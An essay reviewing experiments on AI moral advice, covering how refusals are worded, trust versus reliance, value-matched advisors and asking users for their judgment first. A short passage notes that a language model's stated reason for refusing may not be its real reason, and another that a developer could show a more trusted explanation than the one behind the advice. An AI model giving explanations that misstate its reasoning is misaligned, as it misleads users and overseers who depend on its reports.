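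Suppose the aide asks how to hide the tablet in her patient's food. A more useful refusal than "I can't help with that" would be: "This assistant does not help people secretly give medicine to a competent adult, because its developer treats that as a violation of the adult's right to refuse. The rules can differ for patients who cannot decide for themselves. If you're unsure whether your patient can, the nurse in charge can advise you." The aide learns whose rule it is, which value it protects and which fact would change the answer. She can also disagree with the reasoning, which the shorter refusal leaves out.

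Developers have some reason to say less, because a detailed refusal can show a person with bad intentions how to rephrase the request. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be open about declining but does not always have to give reasons. The concern about rephrasing is serious when someone asks how to make a weapon, but much weaker here, because the aide gains nothing dangerous by learning that the developer objects to deceiving competent patients.

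The longer refusal also has to be true. If a separate filter blocked the request under a written rule, the program could display that rule, as Arkin's governor does. If the language model itself declined because of its training, the rule it cites may be a guess about its own behaviour. The developer can check by changing the fact that the refusal cites. If the assistant still refuses when the aide says that her patient has advanced dementia and that a doctor and the family have agreed to hide the medicine, the patient's competence was probably not the reason, and the message should not cite it.

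## Do explanations change how people use moral advice?

Even a true and readable reason may not change what the aide does. She might skip it and follow the verdict, or find it convincing but do the opposite because she is tired. Experiments on moral advice measure several different responses, and calling them all "trust" makes the results easy to misread.

Trust is an attitude towards the advisor, which researchers usually measure with ratings. Reliance is acting on the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that a person may have to rely on a system she does not trust much. The aide understands the system if she could predict what it would advise for the next patient. Her reflection improves if she thinks the decision through more carefully than she would have alone, for example by noticing a reason she had missed.

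Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Even in fields with clear answers, design changes meant to improve it had mixed results, helping in seven studies, doing harm in five and having no clear effect in six. In ethics, researchers seldom have an agreed answer, so they can count how many aides follow the advice to warn a patient, but not how many were right to. They can judge this only when the advice contains a planted mistake, such as a warning about clots for a patient who refused a vitamin tablet.

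### The footbridge experiment

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports an experiment run in May 2023. Participants judged whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Before answering, each person read advice for or against pushing, attributed to either ChatGPT or a "moral advisor". Some people read an argument with the advice. Others read only the recommendation, which the researchers produced by deleting the argument from ChatGPT's original reply without rewording the recommendation. They analysed the answers of the 1,269 people who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was.

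| Source and advice | Endorsed pushing, with argument | Endorsed pushing, without argument |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: push | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT: do not push | 27% | 23% |
| Moral advisor: push | 75% | 78% |
| Moral advisor: do not push | 18% | 19% |

The recommendation had a large effect, but adding an argument made no statistically significant difference in any row. About 173 people read each version of ChatGPT's advice to push, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the argument was roughly −16 to +2 percentage points. A large boost from the argument is therefore unlikely, although these results don't prove that arguments have no effect.

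People found ChatGPT's advice more plausible when it came with an argument, rating it 3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3.29 without one. They gave ChatGPT less moral authority than the moral advisor (2.28 against 2.91) but followed its advice about as often as the advisor's.

Krügel and colleagues think that people facing a painful choice follow any advice that gets them out of it, then look for a way to justify having done so. Their evidence comes from people who followed advice that came with an argument. Those who believed ChatGPT had written the advice rated it as more plausible than those who read the same text from a moral advisor (4.31 against 3.79). Krügel and colleagues think the first group was making up for ChatGPT's lack of authority, but these people may have expected less of a chatbot and been pleasantly surprised.

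The experiment had no group without advice, and nobody gave a judgment beforehand, so it shows how much people's judgments differed between the two recommendations but not how many people changed their minds. ChatGPT's replies date from December 2022, soon after its release. Krügel and colleagues report that later versions recognise the dilemma and no longer take a side, so the results are better evidence about how readers respond to advice than about how current chatbots answer.

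In the footbridge case, arguments may also add little to the advice, because anyone who reads "push him" can work out that five lives outnumber one. An aide, however, may learn something new from reading that a missed dose could cause a clot.

### Sensible, missing and absurd reasons

In more ordinary dilemmas, there may be reasons that the reader has not thought of. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used cases such as one in which a man agrees to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds that he could get $300 online. In the paper's third study, 663 people in Britain judged a case on a 100-point scale, tried an AI advisor on other problems, and then judged the case again after reading the AI's advice.

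The advice always favoured the selfish option. One version gave sensible reasons, for instance that the uncle would probably understand. Another gave no reasons and restated the dilemma to fill the space. A third gave absurd reasons, for instance that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if they sold for only $200.

The recommendation without reasons moved people 6.9 points towards the selfish option. With sensible reasons, the shift was about 10 points, estimated from the 8.4-point average across the two groups. The difference between these groups was not statistically significant, though the study might not have been large enough to detect a small benefit. Absurd reasons moved people 6.9 points away from the selfish option. The researchers had not predicted this reversal, so it needs to be replicated.

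Landes and his co-authors conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and defer to it unless something looks badly wrong. If they are right, the aide would catch an absurd explanation but miss a mediocre one, which a chat advisor is much more likely to write.

Equal persuasion does not prove that people deferred to the advisor. Someone who reads only "sell it for more money" may think of the reasons herself and find them convincing, so she is not simply deferring. The researchers asked whether the advisor's reasons had made people rethink. The answers differed between versions, but the version explained only about 5% of the variation, and people's reports of their own thinking are a weak measure of reflection.

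The advisor's record made little difference to its influence. In an earlier study with 490 people, Landes and colleagues secretly instructed the advisor to give either useful or useless answers during the trial period. The useless advisor told one person whose teammates were not doing their share to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. People rated its quality about 71 points lower on a 100-point scale. But when both advisors then gave the same sensible-looking advice on the test case, there was no significant difference in how much it influenced people. An aide could similarly judge an advisor to be poor and still follow its next piece of advice.

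### When people already know what is right

Participants had nothing at stake in these judgments. In a 2021 study by Kim, Wen and colleagues, robots advised people who could earn extra money by cheating. Before each person chose, a robot urged honesty by appealing to duty or to the person's character or role. The advice did not reduce cheating overall, although preliminary evidence suggested that the appeal to duty worked better than the other two.

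In 2024, Boyoung Kim and colleagues reported three larger studies with a total of 1,693 participants, and again found that none of the three kinds of advice deterred cheating. People who thought the robot had more moral capacity were more likely to cheat. The researchers suspect reactance, the urge to resist someone who seems to be limiting one's freedom. But this finding is a correlation, so something else related to how people saw the robot may explain the cheating.

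However, Margarita Leib and colleagues, also in 2024, found that advice to lie for money increased lying, while advice to be honest did not increase honesty. The results were the same whether a person or an AI had written the advice. Landes and his co-authors found a milder asymmetry, in which selfish advice changed judgments by an average of 22 points and altruistic advice by 15. Their participants started closer to the altruistic end, so selfish advice had more room to move them.

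People are unsure what is right in the footbridge dilemma, so a recommendation can help them decide. It adds little for someone who is tempted to cheat for money, because that person usually knows that cheating is wrong. Similarly, an aide who is torn about telling the supervisor may well follow an advisor. But an aide who wants to skip her last round already knows that she should look in on her patient, and a reason based on duty, virtue or her role as a carer may not change what she does.

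### Trust ratings

People say that they trust artificial advisors less than human ones. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four studies with 2,604 participants in total. In the second, 1,030 people read advice from a human or an AI advisor with a one-sentence justification. Some advisors appealed to the greater good, while others said that killing is simply wrong or that people have special duties to those close to them. Participants trusted the AI less than a human who gave the same advice, by 0.29 standard deviations. They would also blame someone slightly more for following the AI's advice.

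People trusted utilitarian advisors, whether human or artificial, less than other advisors (0.42). Much of this gap came from disagreement with their advice. After adjusting for disagreement, Myers and Everett still found less trust in advisors who recommended killing one person to save several (0.11), but not in those who recommended helping many strangers over one person close to home.

An explanation that accurately reflects a system's reasoning can reduce people's trust in it. Suppose a system recommends that an aide give a warning because the harm the warning would prevent outweighs the pressure it would put on the patient. The aide may trust the system less after reading this explanation than after reading "a carer has a duty to tell her patient before telling anyone else". A developer who wanted high ratings would have a motive to display the second explanation regardless of how the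 system reached its recommendation.

People may still follow advice from an advisor they rate poorly. Myers and Everett measured trust, blame and expectations, and their question about adopting advice asked only how willing people would be to trust the advisor on other issues. In the first study by Landes and colleagues, 189 people read identical advice attributed either to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a doctorate. They rated the philosopher as more reliable (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100), but the label did not significantly affect their judgments. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) similarly reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries trusted AI advisors less than human ones but still shifted their judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it was duty-based.

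In one study, people questioned Delphi, the model trained on everyday moral judgments, through either a humanlike robot or a web page. They rated its moral competence highly and found it trustworthy, but hesitated to rely on such systems in future. Neither version justified its verdicts, a shortcoming that also troubled the philosophy students who judged a combined model. The study had no version that gave reasons, so it is unclear whether reasons would have made people more willing to rely on Delphi.

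Ratings may also reflect an advisor's manner. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which trust depended on how well the AI's communication style fit the severity of the situation. A chat advisor could therefore gain trust by sounding grave about a blood thinner, even if its reasons were no better.

### Advisors that share the user's values

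Explanations might matter more when they appeal to what the user already cares about. In 2021, Siddharth Mehrotra and colleagues had 89 people team up with five artificial agents whose values resembled their own to different degrees. People gave higher trust ratings to the agents whose values they saw as closer to their own, but the study did not test whether they would rely on those agents more.

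*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) measured how much people relied on machine advice, though it studied similarity in mistakes rather than values. Across its experiments, 901 people estimated ages, predicted reoffending or guessed whether someone wanted a second date. In the main experiment, they answered each question, saw a machine's answer and could then change their own. When the machine disagreed with them, they were more likely to accept its answer if its errors resembled typical human errors. But machines with unfamiliar errors disagreed more often, so people changed more answers overall when advised by them. An advisor whose judgments resemble its user's might be persuasive when it disagrees with them, but it would seldom disagree.

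An advisor can avoid this limit by starting from the user's values and arguing for the option those values seem to count against. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* reports a study of such advisors with 121 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants first read 21 short descriptions of people and rated how similar each person was to them on a six-point scale. The ratings gave scores for values such as benevolence, achievement, security and self-direction. Each of the eight dilemmas set two values against each other, and the researchers assumed that a participant's values favoured the option linked to the higher-scoring value.

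In one dilemma, the user has to choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For someone who scores higher on benevolence than on achievement, the three advisors reply as follows:

| Advisor | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shares decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care about your friend |
| Shares only the decision | Go to the party | Turning up shows competence and helps your reputation |
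| Shares only the reasons | Stay home and prepare | Caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself |

Participants read the three replies side by side and chose which advisor they would ask about a similar decision of their own. They picked the advisor that shared only reasons 40% of the time, the one that shared both reasons and a decision 31%, and the one that shared only a decision 29%. The gap between the first two was 8.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 13.7).

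The two advisors that recommended the favoured option did about equally well, although only one shared the participant's reasons, so this is not a general preference for shared reasons. The researchers suggest that people may want to hear an alternative argued from values they endorse. These replies may also have been more interesting to read, since the argument that a caring friend should stay at home is less obvious than the argument that she should go.

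Participants then considered the same advisors for new tasks, without seeing what the advisors would say. For six tasks, such as answering a hostile comment or screening job applicants, participants chose whom they would consult and whom they would allow to act for them. For five others, they chose who could draft a reply to a friend. The balance between the advisor that shared only the reasons and the one that shared both moved 12.9 points towards the second, leaving no clear favourite. Participants refused all three advisors in 12% of choices about consulting, 27% about drafting and 38% about acting. The rise from 12% to 38% is the study's firmest result, because both figures come from the same six tasks.

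### What the value profiles leave open

The researchers never asked participants what they would do themselves, and they acknowledge that their measure captures a person's values but not necessarily her decisions. A person may care more about her friends than her career and still think that this week's presentation comes first. The advisor that was supposed to share only her reasons would then share her decision too. If many participants were like this, the 40% may largely reflect agreement with the advisor's decision.

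They also left out a fourth kind of advisor, one that recommends the less favoured option and argues from the less favoured value. Without it, they could not test whether people liked hearing the opposite recommendation regardless of the reason given. The change between the two stages is also hard to interpret. In the second stage, the tasks were new, and participants could reread the advisors' earlier replies but not see what the advisors would say about the new tasks. Participants could also choose no advisor. Any of these differences might have weakened the earlier preference.

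Participants in the study chose an advisor to consult but did not act on any advice, so their choices are closer to a measure of trust than of reliance. The researchers also did not measure whether the unexpected recommendation made anyone reconsider.

### Do the two experiments conflict?

Krügel and colleagues found that adding an argument did not change people's judgments, while the participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* seemed to care which argument an advisor gave. The two findings are compatible. In the first experiment, each person saw one piece of advice and then judged a dilemma. In the second, every advisor gave reasons, and people compared three advisors side by side. People may overlook a difference when they read a single reply, even if it is obvious in a comparison. They may also use reasons to decide whom to ask and then largely ignore them when deciding what to do.

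That combination would be worrying because an aide might choose an advisor that cites her patient's autonomy, then accept its recommendation to call the supervisor without checking whether autonomy supports it. Shared reasons offer her little protection, since an advisor can cite autonomy for either option. Neither experiment tested this sequence. A test would need to record people's own judgments, let them choose an advisor, and then vary whether its reasons support its recommendation.

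Unlike the two experiments, Krarup and colleagues' test of HERA's explanations measured understanding. Its results suggest that people can learn from an explanation how a system reaches its conclusions, whether or not the explanation changes their own decision. This gives a care home a reason to show explanations, because an aide who can predict a bad recommendation is better able to refuse it.

### Asking for the user's judgment first

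If people accept any recommendation that looks good enough, a system could make them think before they see one. It might show the aide its advice only after she has said what she would do and why. This would also keep her in practice at making such decisions herself.

The best-known evidence comes from a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than ordinary explanations did. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

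People can rely less on advice without using it better. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. They may have wanted to defend the answer they had already given. Similarly, an aide who has just written that her patient is being stubborn might dismiss a good argument for leaving the patient alone.

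Asking people for their own judgment first does not stop advice from influencing them either. Landes and his co-authors recorded participants' own judgments early in their second and third studies so they could measure any change, and the advice still influenced them. Every participant gave this first judgment, so the results cannot show how much it reduced the advice's influence. Much of this research has the same limitation. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a procedure with several steps, which typically records a person's own answer before showing the advice. This is a sensible way to measure reliance, but it may also reduce it, so people who see the advice immediately could rely on it more than these experiments suggest.

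Questions may work better than a simple delay. In a 2023 experiment by Valdemar Danry and colleagues, 204 people judged whether the reasoning in statements on divisive social topics was logically valid. They did better when an AI framed its explanation as a question than when it told them why the reasoning failed. This supports the idea behind Socratic advisors, but the participants were judging logic, which has definite answers that a decision about a patient's refusal usually lacks.

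Krügel and colleagues doubt that chatbots can reliably avoid giving moral advice, because many everyday decisions involve moral problems. They put more hope in users learning how chatbots work and developing firmer moral views, which they expect would make people less dependent on advice. They did not test this. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* offers slight support, since participants with a stronger preference between the competing values were more likely to refuse every advisor, both for consulting (a correlation of 0.23) and for drafting (0.29). But firm views can be wrong, and people who refuse all advice also miss good advice.

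To find out whether asking staff for their own judgment before giving advice improves moral reflection, a care home would need to look at more than how often they follow the system. It could ask half of them for a judgment first and give everyone the same invented patients. In some cases, the advice would rest on a planted mistake, such as the wrong medicine. In others, it would mention something relevant that staff often overlook, such as a patient's difficulty in swallowing. If asking first improved reflection, staff would reject the advice more often in the first kind of case and change their minds more often in the second. If they followed the advice less often in both, asking first would only have made them less willing to take advice.

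The home would also have to decide when the extra step is worth the time. If aides must type a reason for every refused vitamin tablet, they will soon start entering "n/a". They are more likely to give a real answer if the system requires a reason only for refusals that carry a serious risk. A wrong decision would matter most in those cases, and a minute's delay would usually do little harm.
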